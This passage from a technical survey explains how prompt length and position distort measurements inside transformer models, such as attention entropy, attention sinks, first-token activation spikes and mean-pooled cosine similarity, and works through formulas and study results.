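| Constant entropy of 1 nat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Half a nat below the maximum | 2.54 | 4.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the sink head, the normalised value still quadruples. In the head with constant entropy, the raw value does not depend on length, so dividing it by a number that grows with length makes later tokens look more focused. A head that always attends to the same few neighbouring tokens would behave like this. If a study reports only normalised entropy, such a head could make attention look more selective in long conversations than in short code prompts.

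The third head behaves as expected for a head without a sink whose scores vary randomly around a common average. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, entropy in a long text is approximately $\ln n - \sigma^2/2$, so with $\sigma = 1$ it stays about half a nat below the maximum, $\ln n$. Subtracting the maximum from the entropy would remove the length effect in this head, whereas dividing by the maximum would only reduce it.

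Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that normalised entropy approaches 1 for any softmax head with bounded scores. This follows from the upper and lower limits above, which together give

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{\ln n} \le \frac{H}{\ln n} \le 1.$$

Normalised entropy can approach 1 extremely slowly. With $\delta = 6$, its lower bound reaches 0.9 only at about $10^{26}$ tokens, so normalised entropy can keep changing over any length a researcher might use. The result also means that a head with bounded scores cannot keep its entropy constant indefinitely as tokens are added, though it can over ordinary lengths if each new token scores low enough.

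They also show that the result depends on softmax. An alternative called entmax gives exactly zero weight to tokens that score below a threshold. Adding a token that scores below this threshold leaves the other weights unchanged, and entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens with non-zero weight.

Attention entropy can differ greatly between heads in the same model. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a 1.1-billion-parameter model without position encoding, entropy levelled off near 1 in some heads and near 10 in others. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, so these values may not be in nats. No single divisor suits both kinds of head, and whether the average over heads still rises or falls with length after division depends on the mix of heads.

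Measured entropy also depends on whether heads are averaged before or after computing it. Li and colleagues average the attention weights over all heads in a layer before computing entropy. Suppose one head attends only to the sink and another only to the previous token. Each has zero entropy, but the entropy of their averaged weights is $\ln 2$. A layer can therefore have high entropy by this measure even if every head is sharply focused, as long as the heads focus on different tokens.

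Li and colleagues took other precautions against length effects when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. They ranked tokens by normalised entropy within each response and trained on only the lowest or highest 20%, so they never compared entropy values between responses of different lengths. Training on the low-entropy tokens was stable, while training on the high-entropy tokens collapsed in five of eight runs. Training on only the first or last 20% of each response did not reproduce this pattern, which is good evidence that the result is not just an effect of position. Normalised entropy may still depend on position, however, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that context length can influence it.

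Some studies use raw entropy. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) plots it layer by layer for a small-grid puzzle and a large-grid puzzle. In the encoder-decoder model, attention is restricted to the tokens of the test grid. If each cell were one token, a 20-by-20 grid would have a maximum entropy 1.39 nats higher than a 10-by-10 grid, so a difference between the two puzzles is hard to interpret. The main comparison avoids this problem by using the same puzzle in models trained on small or large grids. After large-grid training, entropy in the encoder-decoder model fell to about 1 nat in the final layers, well below the level after small-grid training.

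### Using a fixed number of tokens

Another approach is to compute entropy over a fixed number of tokens, so that its maximum doesn't grow with the number of visible tokens. Top-$k$ entropy uses only the $k$ largest attention weights, rescaled to sum to one. Fixed-position entropy does the same with the weights on the first $K$ tokens of the text.

Both remove the effect of length in the simple sink example. With $k = 10$ or $K = 10$, the calculation always includes the sink and nine tokens with equal scores, so entropy is 0.15 nats at position 20 and at every later position.

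However, the number has to be small enough for the shortest prompts. Li and colleagues use 256 for both measures. A token before position 255 sees fewer than 256 tokens, so its entropy is the raw value. In the sink example, entropy with this setting still rises from 0.33 nats at position 20 to 2.81 at position 255, then stays constant. A setting of 256 would therefore not correct a comparison between 20-token and 200-token prompts.

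With real scores, top-$k$ entropy can also change after the text has passed $k$ tokens. The nine highest scores among 200 tokens will usually be higher than the nine highest among 20, and so closer to the sink's score. A small $k$ also hides differences between heads. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 10 tokens has the same top-10 entropy as one that spreads it evenly over 200.

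Fixed-position entropy has a different weakness in that it leaves out recent text. At position 1,000, a head that attends mainly to the previous few tokens may give the first 256 almost no attention. Rescaling those weights to sum to 1 then gives the entropy of a part of the head's attention that hardly affects its output. In a chat prompt, the first tokens may also come mostly from the template or the system message.

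In Li and colleagues' comparison of high-entropy and low-entropy tokens, the choice of entropy measure changed which group attended farther back. When they grouped tokens by raw entropy, the high-entropy group attended to much more distant text. With normalised entropy, the low-entropy group attended slightly farther back, and with top-256 entropy the difference was weak. The gap under raw entropy became much smaller when they used only the first 512 tokens of each response. This suggests that much of the gap came from position, since later tokens have both higher raw entropy and more distant text to attend to.

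Under all these measures, however, high-entropy tokens needed more context tokens to account for a given share of their attention. This is reassuring but not surprising, since entropy and the number of tokens needed both measure how widely attention is spread.

### The same tokens with more text before them

In ordinary text, early and late positions differ in their words as well as in the number of visible tokens. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the final tokens the same and adding text in front of them. The table gives the mean absolute change in entropy, in nats, from its value at the training length of 8,192 tokens (8K).

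| Type of attention | 16K tokens | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.709 | 1.664 | 2.635 |
| Full attention with logarithmic scaling | 0.360 | 0.850 | 1.310 |
| DashAttention | 0.510 | 1.026 | 1.381 |
| NSA | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.313 |
| HiLS | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.201 |

These values are absolute changes, so they do not show whether entropy rose or fell. For full attention, average entropy rose by 2.63 nats between 8K and 64K. This is almost identical to the mean absolute change, so nearly all the changes must have been increases.

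The rise is larger than the increase in maximum entropy, which is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. Entropy as a fraction of its maximum also rises, from 0.49 to 0.64. A falling sink share could produce this pattern even if the scores stayed the same, as in the example with $g = 6$. But these small models were also working beyond their training length, which may have changed the scores, and the results do not separate the two explanations.

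The last three designs in the table are sparse, meaning each query attends to only part of the text. HiLS selects up to 32 blocks of 63 tokens and adds a window of 512 recent tokens, so a query can attend to at most about 2,500 tokens, however long the text is. NSA also selects a fixed number of blocks but combines them with a compressed version of the earlier text. DashAttention can select more blocks as the text grows, and its entropy changed several times more than that of the other two.

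Fixing the number of blocks does not by itself keep entropy stable. All the models in the table use HoPE, a version of rotary encoding that keeps only the faster rotations. When HiLS used standard rotary encoding instead, its entropy changed by 2.367 nats at 16K, more than three times the change in full attention with HoPE. At that length, the slower rotations reach angles that did not occur in training.

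A model can have stable attention entropy and still attend to the wrong tokens. NSA's entropy changed little, but when the task was to find one fact in a long text, it ranked the relevant block first in at least one layer in 29% of cases at 8K tokens and 10% at 64K. HiLS did so in at least 95% of cases at every length.

### Logarithmic attention scaling

Multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 increases the differences between them and makes attention sharper. Hu and colleagues applied this to full attention without retraining the model. They multiplied the query at position $i$ by

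$$\alpha(i) = 1 + 0.1 \ln\left(\max\left(\frac{i+1}{8192},\, 1\right)\right).$$

The factor is 1 for the first 8,192 positions and reaches about 1.21 at 64K. Using it roughly halved the change in entropy at every length measured.

The sink formula shows why the factor grows logarithmically. If all the other tokens have equal scores, the odds of attending to the sink are $e^{\alpha g}/i$. When $i$ doubles, $\alpha g$ must rise by $\ln 2$ to keep these odds constant. A coefficient of 0.1 achieves this for a head with $g = 10$, but a head with $g = 6$ would need about 0.17. Using one coefficient for all heads therefore sharpens some too little and others too much.

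The sharper attention also improved the model's answers. At 32K, accuracy at finding a single fact rose from 75% to 100%, and accuracy at finding the right fact among several similar ones rose from 4% to 97%. The spread of attention therefore helped cause the errors. On the harder task of following a chain of variables, accuracy rose only from 5% to 18%.

Wang and colleagues found that their model without position encoding needed a scaling factor of about 1.2 at twice its training length, 1.5 at four times and 1.8 at eight times. These factors also grow roughly with the logarithm of length, but faster than in the formula above. Scaling did not fix a comparable model with standard rotary encoding, probably because that model failed on rotations it had not seen in training. When Wang and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each of the 704 heads, the more focused heads within a layer needed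 larger factors.

Vasylenko and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model that learned its own scaling factors. The factors differed clearly between heads, and a linear function of $\ln n$ fitted many of them poorly. A power of $\ln n$, with a separate exponent for each head, fitted better. This is further evidence against correcting every head's entropy with the same function of length.

The scaling Hu and colleagues use has no effect on prompts within the first 8,192 positions, so comparing a 20-token prompt with a 400-token prompt in such a model would show the same length effect as without the scaling.

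### Training on longer texts lowers entropy

Attention entropy also depends on the sequence lengths used in training. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same amount of computation for each. At each of several test lengths, models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy.

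This finding is compatible with entropy rising with position. Within one model, more visible tokens tend to spread attention out. Training on longer texts can lead a model to counteract this with larger differences between scores, which also makes its attention sharper on short texts. The finding also fits the stronger sinks that Barbero and colleagues saw after training on longer contexts, although Muhtar and colleagues did not test whether sinks caused the lower entropy.

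The fraction of attention weights below fixed thresholds, such as 0.001, also rose with training length. This comparison is fair because the models processed texts of equal length, but the same measure would be misleading across prompts of different lengths. A query that attends evenly to 8,192 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.00012. All its weights fall below 0.001, so the measure would classify it as completely sparse even though its entropy is at the maximum.

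## Activation norms at the first token and at later positions

In most current models, the first token has a far larger activation norm than other tokens through most of the layers, an effect many studies have measured. Norms at later positions can also drift up or down, because the size of an attention head's output depends on how many tokens it averages. Direct measurements of this drift are scarce.

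### The spike at the first token

The first token's large norm comes from a few massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as entries of a token's state that exceed 100 in magnitude and are at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. Llama-2-13B has two of them, both at the first token, with average values of −1,277.5 and −787.8 over 100 sequences. These two entries alone give the state a norm of about 1,500. If all 5,120 entries had the median magnitude of 0.4, the norm would be about 29. The two values barely depend on the text, and their standard deviations across the sequences are about 1% of their averages.

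Ruscio and colleagues measured the first token's norm at several depths. The values below are the same for every prompt with the same start token.

| Measured after | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| Layer 1 | 19.92 | 6.02 |
| Layer 6 | 593.68 | 265.00 |
| Layer 12 | 593.29 | 265.07 |
| Layer 16 | 594.70 | 265.10 |
| Layer 21 | 594.55 | 268.78 |
| Last layer (28 or 32) | 248.03 | 325.84 |

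The middle-layer values are about 14 times the norm of a typical later token, so a typical later token has a norm of about 42 in Llama and 19 in Mistral.

Models without a start token also have the spike. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several tasks, each with a different first token. Once the spike had formed, the first token's norm and direction were nearly the same for all the inputs. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that when the start token was removed from a model that normally has one, the new first token still developed an inflated norm and a consistent direction within two layers. The smaller entries in the first token's activation vector can still differ, which would explain why some heads in Qwen-2.5-3B produce outputs that depend on the first token's identity.

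Some models also have activation spikes after the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-2-7B at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, they also occur at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". A code prompt usually contains a line break within its first few tokens, while a short question may contain neither a line break nor a full stop. Two categories of prompt with equal length can therefore have different numbers of spikes in Llama-2-7B.

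### How the spike forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the spike to feed-forward networks in one or two early layers. For a few entries $k$ of the state, such a network acts approximately as

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(u \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the rescaled state, $u$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. If the state points along $u$, all these entries become huge together, in nearly fixed proportions. Other states have a small inner product with $u$, and squaring makes it smaller still.

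The first token reaches this direction because it attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and in trained models this map turns its state towards $u$. Attention mixes later tokens with the text before them, and they rarely align with $u$. Punctuation tokens can align with it because they attend mostly to themselves in many early-layer heads.

In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward network in layer 2 produces the spike, and the one in layer 31 of 32 cancels it by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, layer 7 produces the spike and layers 35 and 36 cancel it. The layers between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries, so the spike stays almost unchanged in the residual stream. This matches the flat middle rows of the table above. Shi and colleagues also traced the spike to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, where the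 first token's largest values grow several hundredfold.

The last row of the table fits this account only for Llama-3.2-3B. In Mistral-7B, the first token's norm is higher after the last layer than in the middle. Cancellation affects particular entries, so the last layer may remove the spike and write large values elsewhere. We cannot tell this apart from a spike that remains by looking at the norm alone. Other tokens' norms also grow with depth, so the ratio of 14 may not hold at the last layer. Comparisons between studies therefore need to use norms from similar depths.

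### Why models tolerate the spike

In most current models, the rescaling before each attention or feed-forward step leaves the residual stream itself as it is, a design called pre-norm. With RMSNorm, the most common method, the rescaled state is

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

apart from learned weights, where $d$ is the number of entries. No entry of $\tilde h$ can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 in Llama-3.2-3B, so even an activation in the thousands reaches the next step at a moderate size. The other entries shrink almost to zero, which is why the rescaled state is nearly the same in every prompt.

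A large norm also keeps the state's direction stable. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* uses the approximation that a small update $\delta$ changes the rescaled state by $\delta_\perp / r$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the update perpendicular to the state and $r$ is the root mean square of the state's entries. A state with 14 times the usual norm therefore turns one-fourteenth as far under the same update. McClendon and colleagues add that a state's magnitude affects the training signal passed back through the layers.

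Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the role of normalisation by training 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in this respect.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Also on each step's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Also on each step's output, with attention inputs normalised only as queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
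| Entry-by-entry squashing (DynamicTanh) | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The models predicted text about equally well and all had many sink heads, even though their largest activations differed by a factor of about 40. Training settings also affect the largest activation, which reached 12,275 in a pre-norm model trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). That model had slightly worse perplexity. A difference in first-token norms between two models is therefore weak evidence that one processes text better than the other.

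Two smaller experiments also link the spike to normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares versions of GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences. The first token's norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 with normalisation, but stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer in a version without it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, trained nine-layer models to imitate Qwen3-8B, adding three layers at a time. With pre-norm, tokens at document boundaries ended up with 37 times the root-mean-square size of regular tokens. When the model normalised the residual stream after every update, the two kinds of token were almost the same size.

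The spike carries almost no information about the prompt, but a trained model depends on it. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama-2-13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 4.88. The model uses the spike as a constant, so a high norm at the first token does not indicate intense processing of a particular task.

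### Why attention output can shrink along the text

The spike affects only a few tokens, but the number of visible tokens changes at every position. A head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ of the value vectors $v_j$. Suppose that each entry of these vectors has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the vectors are independent of each other and of the weights. The variances of independent terms add up, so each entry of the output has variance

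$$\operatorname{Var}(y_i) = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{i} a_{ij}^2.$$

If one token receives all the attention, the squared attention weights sum to 1 and the output is as large as a single value vector. If all $i+1$ visible tokens receive equal attention, the squared weights sum to $1/(i+1)$. The output's norm then falls as $1/\sqrt{i+1}$, because the value vectors point in different directions and increasingly cancel as the head averages more of them. The norm is about 0.22 times that of a typical value vector at position 20, 0.07 times at position 200 and 0.02 times at position 2,000.

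Heads that focus on a few tokens also lose variance eventually. Their weights add up to one, so the sum of the squared weights cannot exceed the largest weight. Veličković and colleagues' result on dispersion shows that this largest weight tends to zero as the text grows.

Real value vectors are not independent, and even a weak correlation removes most of the decline. If the same entry has correlation $\rho$ between any two tokens, the variance becomes

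$$\sigma^2\Bigl[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j a_{ij}^2\Bigr].$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and even attention, the output's relative norm is 0.38 at position 20 and 0.32 at positions 200 and 2,000. The norm levels off because cancellation removes only the components that differ between tokens.

The norm of a head's output also has a lower limit above zero if the attention-weighted mean of the value vectors is not zero. This can happen even if the unweighted mean is zero, because a head that favours certain tokens averages mainly their values. As the text grows, the output approaches a fixed vector, so its variance across texts falls towards zero while its norm stays above zero.

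### Experiments on vanishing variance

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, prove that the variance vanishes for independent tokens from a finite vocabulary whose value vectors average to zero. They then tested this in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. At each of several lengths, they ran 100 sequences through the model and computed the standard deviation of one fixed entry of the attention output across the sequences. They used three kinds of input:

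- random tokens, with the model's position encoding removed
- random tokens, with position encoding
- consecutive sentences from a long text, with position encoding

For random tokens without position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, the rate derived for even attention. It also fell clearly in the other two cases, although they violate the independence assumption.

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) similarly showed that the variance of attention output shrinks with position in a randomly initialised transformer without position encoding, and that this effect persists after full pretraining.

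Li, Boduljak and Zhou also tested whether the shrinkage harms performance. They trained a model with one layer and one head on sets of up to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. Over 100 training runs, normalising the attention output raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 49.2% at finding the largest of 4,096 items, and from 38.7% to 44.1% at looking up an entry in a dictionary of that size. The gains are reliable but small, so the shrinkage explains only part of the model's failure on long inputs.

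The Llama experiment measured how much one entry of one layer's attention output varied across texts. It did not measure the norm of the residual stream, which also includes the token's own embedding and the output of the feed-forward network. If the entry has a large average value, its standard deviation can fall substantially while its typical size hardly changes. The result supports the averaging argument but does not show that activation norms fall with position.

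### How a sink can reverse the drift

A head with an attention sink can produce larger outputs at later positions. In the earlier example of a sink with a constant gap $g$ and an even remainder, each of the $i$ other tokens has the weight $1/(e^g+i)$. If the sink's value vector is zero, only these tokens contribute, and the sum of their squared weights is $i/(e^g+i)^2$. The output's norm is therefore proportional to

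$$\frac{\sqrt{i}}{e^g+i}.$$

The norm rises until $i = e^g$ and then falls. At first, the growing share of attention on ordinary tokens outweighs the cancellation between them, but cancellation dominates once the sink has lost half of its share. The table gives the norm relative to that of a typical value vector.

| Gap $g$ | Position 20 | Position 200 | Position 2,000 | Highest at position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
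| 0 (even attention) | 0.213 | 0.070 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.064 | 0.022 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 403 |
| 8.32 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 4,105 |

Between positions 20 and 200, the output shrinks by two-thirds in the head with even attention, doubles in the head with $g = 6$ and triples in the head with $g = 8.32$. But heads with strong sinks contribute little to the total, so the combined output can shrink even when most heads' outputs grow. In a layer with one evenly attending head and nine heads with $g = 6$, all with independent outputs of the same scale, the norm of the combined output falls from about 0.22 at position 20 to 0.10 at position 200.

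The assumption of a zero value vector is only approximately true, since Gu and colleagues found small but nonzero values in Llama-3-8B, as did Barbero and colleagues in Gemma 7B. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output in Llama-2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical at every position, so tokens with massive activations add a roughly constant vector to the output.

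Even a very short value vector at the sink can change this result. Suppose that $g = 6$ and the sink's value vector is 5% as long as a typical one. At position 20, the sink has 95% of the attention and contributes about 0.048 of a typical value vector's length to the output, over four times as much as all the other tokens together. The total norm then falls from 0.049 at position 20 to 0.041 at position 200 and 0.020 at position 2,000. It is larger at position 200 than at position 20 only if the sink's value vector is less than about 3% as long as a typical one. The attention pattern alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the norm of a head's output rises or falls with position.

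### From attention output to activation norm

Changes in attention output have a weaker effect on the activation norm, because a layer adds its update $w$ to a state $h$ that may already be large:

$$\lVert h + w \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot w + \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Suppose $h$ has a norm of 10 and the update is perpendicular to it. If the update's norm falls from 3 to 1, the norm of the sum falls from 10.44 to 10.05, or by less than 4%. If the update instead points in the same direction as $h$, the norm of the sum falls from 13 to 11, or by 15%. The overall drift depends on how such changes combine over many layers and how the feed-forward networks respond to them. The derivations above do not determine the drift's size or direction, so it has to be measured.

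### Measured norms by position

Few papers plot the mean activation norm against position. Most work on spikes compares the first token with all other tokens as a group, or gives one typical value for later positions. The most direct evidence comes from Aparin and Gaintseva, who plotted the mean norm at each position for seven models, separately for prompt tokens and generated tokens. They used ten collections of text, including news, scientific papers, stories and code.

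In the Llama and Qwen models, activation norms in the prompt depended strongly on position, mainly because of the first token. The variation between prompts at a given position stabilized after the first few tokens. During generation, the mean norm at a given layer was nearly constant across positions in most of the instruction-tuned models.

Aparin and Gaintseva also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. The table gives its average over the ten collections, measured three-quarters of the way through each model's layers.

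| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

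The middle column sets a minimum size for the spikes. If the largest norm in a set is $r$ times the smallest, the coefficient of variation cannot exceed $(r-1)/(2\sqrt{r})$. For $r = 14$ this limit is 174%, so a spike of the size that Ruscio and colleagues measured could account for the result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The value for Qwen2.5-7B requires a ratio of at least about 94 in one or more of the text collections, so a factor of 14 is not a safe general estimate of the spike.

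The first column suggests that drift at later positions is modest in the Llama and Qwen models. Last-token norms varied by only 6% to 9% within each collection, and those tokens were at different positions if the prompts differed in length. Average norms could still differ between collections, such as code and news.

The flat profile during generation is weaker evidence against drift because generated tokens can already attend to the whole prompt. Under even attention, going from 300 to 400 visible tokens reduces the norm of a head's output by only 13%, whereas going from 20 to 400 reduces it by 78%. Averaging should have the largest effect at early prompt positions, but the first-token spike makes a smaller drift there hard to see on the same plot.

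The Llama base model is an exception during generation. Its norms have a coefficient of variation of 89.6%, compared with 12.5% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model's norms varied most in the later layers. A chat model can therefore have stable norms in its responses even when its base model does not.

Gemma-2-9B differs from the other models even when the measurement uses only the last prompt token. Its coefficient of variation ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's normalisation after each step, though they did not test that explanation by changing the design. Higher variation also means a study needs more prompts to estimate the average norm precisely. With 100 prompts per category, a coefficient of 52.7% gives a standard error of about 5% of the average, compared with less than 1% in the Llama and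 Qwen models.

Gemma models can have a first-token spike too. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B, the norm at position 0 is 11 times the usual size. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to whether its first token needs separate treatment. Plotting the norm by position for a few prompts, at the layer under study, is enough to find out.

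## How averaging over tokens turns position effects into length effects

If a measurement varies with position, its average over a prompt's tokens varies with the prompt's length. Two categories of prompts can then have different averages simply because one category has longer prompts.

### The average over tokens

Let $\mu(i)$ be the position profile, the average measurement at position $i$. The expected average over a prompt of $n$ tokens is

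$$S(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mu(i).$$

Suppose that two categories have the same profile, but one has prompts of length $n_A$ and the other has longer prompts of length $n_B$. Their averages differ by

$$S(n_A) - S(n_B) = \left(1 - \frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)\bigl[S(n_A) - \bar\mu_{\text{extra}}\bigr],$$

where $\bar\mu_{\text{extra}}$ is the profile's average over positions $n_A$ to $n_B - 1$, which only the longer prompts have. The whole difference comes from length, and it disappears only if these extra positions have the same average as the shared ones.

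If the first token has a norm of 593 and every later token has a norm of 42, roughly as in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the average norm over a prompt of $n$ tokens is $S(n) = 42 + 551/n$. That gives 69.6 for a 20-token prompt and 44.8 for a 200-token prompt. The shorter prompt's average is 55% higher entirely because of the first token.

Leaving out the first token removes the gap in this example, but it would not if the later norms drifted with position. Suppose they rise slightly, from 42 at position 1 to 47.3 at position 199, following $\mu(i) = 42 + \ln i$.

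| Profile | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | Short relative to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike, no drift | 69.6 | 44.8 | +55% |
| Spike, no drift, first token left out | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0% |
| Spike and drift | 71.5 | 49.0 | +46% |
| Spike and drift, first token left out | 44.1 | 46.3 | −5% |

With drift, removing the first token reverses the sign of the difference. The remaining 5% difference is also entirely due to length, though a researcher might mistake it for the real task effect.

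The first-token spike matters most in short prompts, because its contribution to the average falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the prompt length. Between prompts of lengths $n_A$ and $n_B$, the drift changes the average by roughly $\ln(n_B/n_A)$. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, the spike changes the average by 0.14 and the drift changes it by 0.69. Removing the first token therefore does little to correct comparisons between long prompts.

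The size of the error also depends on the model. For each model, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* gives the largest ratio of the first token's norm to the usual norm at any layer. The last column below shows the result of the pooling formula for each ratio, assuming no drift.

| Model | Largest ratio | At layer | 20-token average divided by 200-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 2 | 6.5 |
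| Mistral-7B | 203 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 42 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 7 | 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.02 |

These are the worst layers. In the middle layers, where later tokens have larger norms, the ratio is about 14 in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Still, the same choice of prompts could produce a sixfold difference in one model and almost none in another, which might look like a difference in how the models handle the task.

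Giving two categories the same average length does not always solve the problem. Suppose that every prompt in one category has 110 tokens, while half of the prompts in the other have 20 and half have 200. In the example without drift, the average of the prompt averages is 47.0 for the first category and 57.2 for the second, because the 20-token prompts raise the second average by more than the 200-token prompts lower it. If the researcher instead pools all the tokens in each category before averaging, both averages are 47.0, because in each category one token in 110 is a first token.

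### Other summaries of the norm

The table applies several summaries to the example with a spike and no drift.

| Summary | All tokens, $n = 20$ | All tokens, $n = 200$ | Without the first, $n = 20$ | Without the first, $n = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69.6 | 44.8 | 42 | 42 |
| Sum | 1,391 | 8,951 | 798 | 8,358 |
| Frobenius norm | 621 | 838 | 183 | 592 |
| Root mean square | 139 | 59 | 42 | 42 |
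| Coefficient of variation | 173% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum | 593 | 593 | 42 | 42 |
| Last token | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a prompt's states, so it grows with the number of tokens. Dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the root mean square, which still depends on length because squaring gives the first token even more influence than it has in the mean. The division changes the short prompts' value from smaller than the long prompts' to 2.3 times as large.

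Measures of spread also depend on prompt length. Aparin and Gaintseva computed the coefficient of variation over a growing number of prompt positions, starting from the first. The early sink positions strongly affected the result, but less so as later tokens were added. A finding that code has more variable norms than conversation could therefore be due only to the code prompts being shorter.

The maximum is the same at both lengths because the first token has the largest norm in each prompt. Without that token, the maximum tends to rise with length, since a longer prompt has more tokens that could have extreme values. If the later norms varied independently around 42 with a standard deviation of 3, the expected maximum would be 47.5 for the 20-token prompt and 50.2 for the 200-token prompt.

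Max pooling applies the same idea to each entry of the state separately. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares it with mean pooling and the last token's state as ways to detect environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content, possibly because it preserves strong signals that occur in only a few tokens. Preserving such signals also makes it more sensitive to outliers. Appending text can raise entries of the result but never lower them. Massive activations affect the result only if they are positive, so the two large negative values in Llama-2-13B's first token would have no effect.

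Measuring only the last token avoids the first-token spike but includes the full effect of any drift along the text. For the attention sink with $g = 6$, the last token's sink share is 0.96 in a 20-token prompt and 0.67 in a 200-token one. The average over all tokens falls less, from 0.98 to 0.81, because both averages include the early positions. The last token is therefore better for measuring activation norms in models with a large spike, but worse for measuring sink share in this example.

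### Averaged vectors and cosine similarity

Many studies average the states themselves into one vector per prompt, then compare prompts by the cosine similarity of these vectors. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) shows that this similarity tends to rise with length when all states share a direction, as they do in most language models.

They write each state as $h_i = c + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $c$ is a vector common to all tokens and $\epsilon_i$ is independent noise in $d$ dimensions. Averaging $n$ tokens preserves $c$ but reduces the noise's expected squared length from $\sigma^2 d$ to $\sigma^2 d/n$. Longer prompts therefore have averages closer to $c$, and so closer to each other. With $\rho = \sigma^2 d/\lVert c\rVert^2$, the expected cosine is approximately

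$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/n_A)(1+\rho/n_B)}}.$$

If single tokens have a typical cosine of 0.5 with each other, then $\rho = 1$, and the expected cosine is 0.95 between two 20-token prompts and 0.995 between two 200-token prompts. This difference is small, but it can explain much of the variation if all the measured cosines are close to 1. However, real tokens are not independent, and a text's topic does not average out as noise does.

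Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier researchers had used cosine similarity to argue that code models represent other languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar measured "Python proximity" as a language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest to the longest token count explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in Python proximity. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% between English and German sentences.

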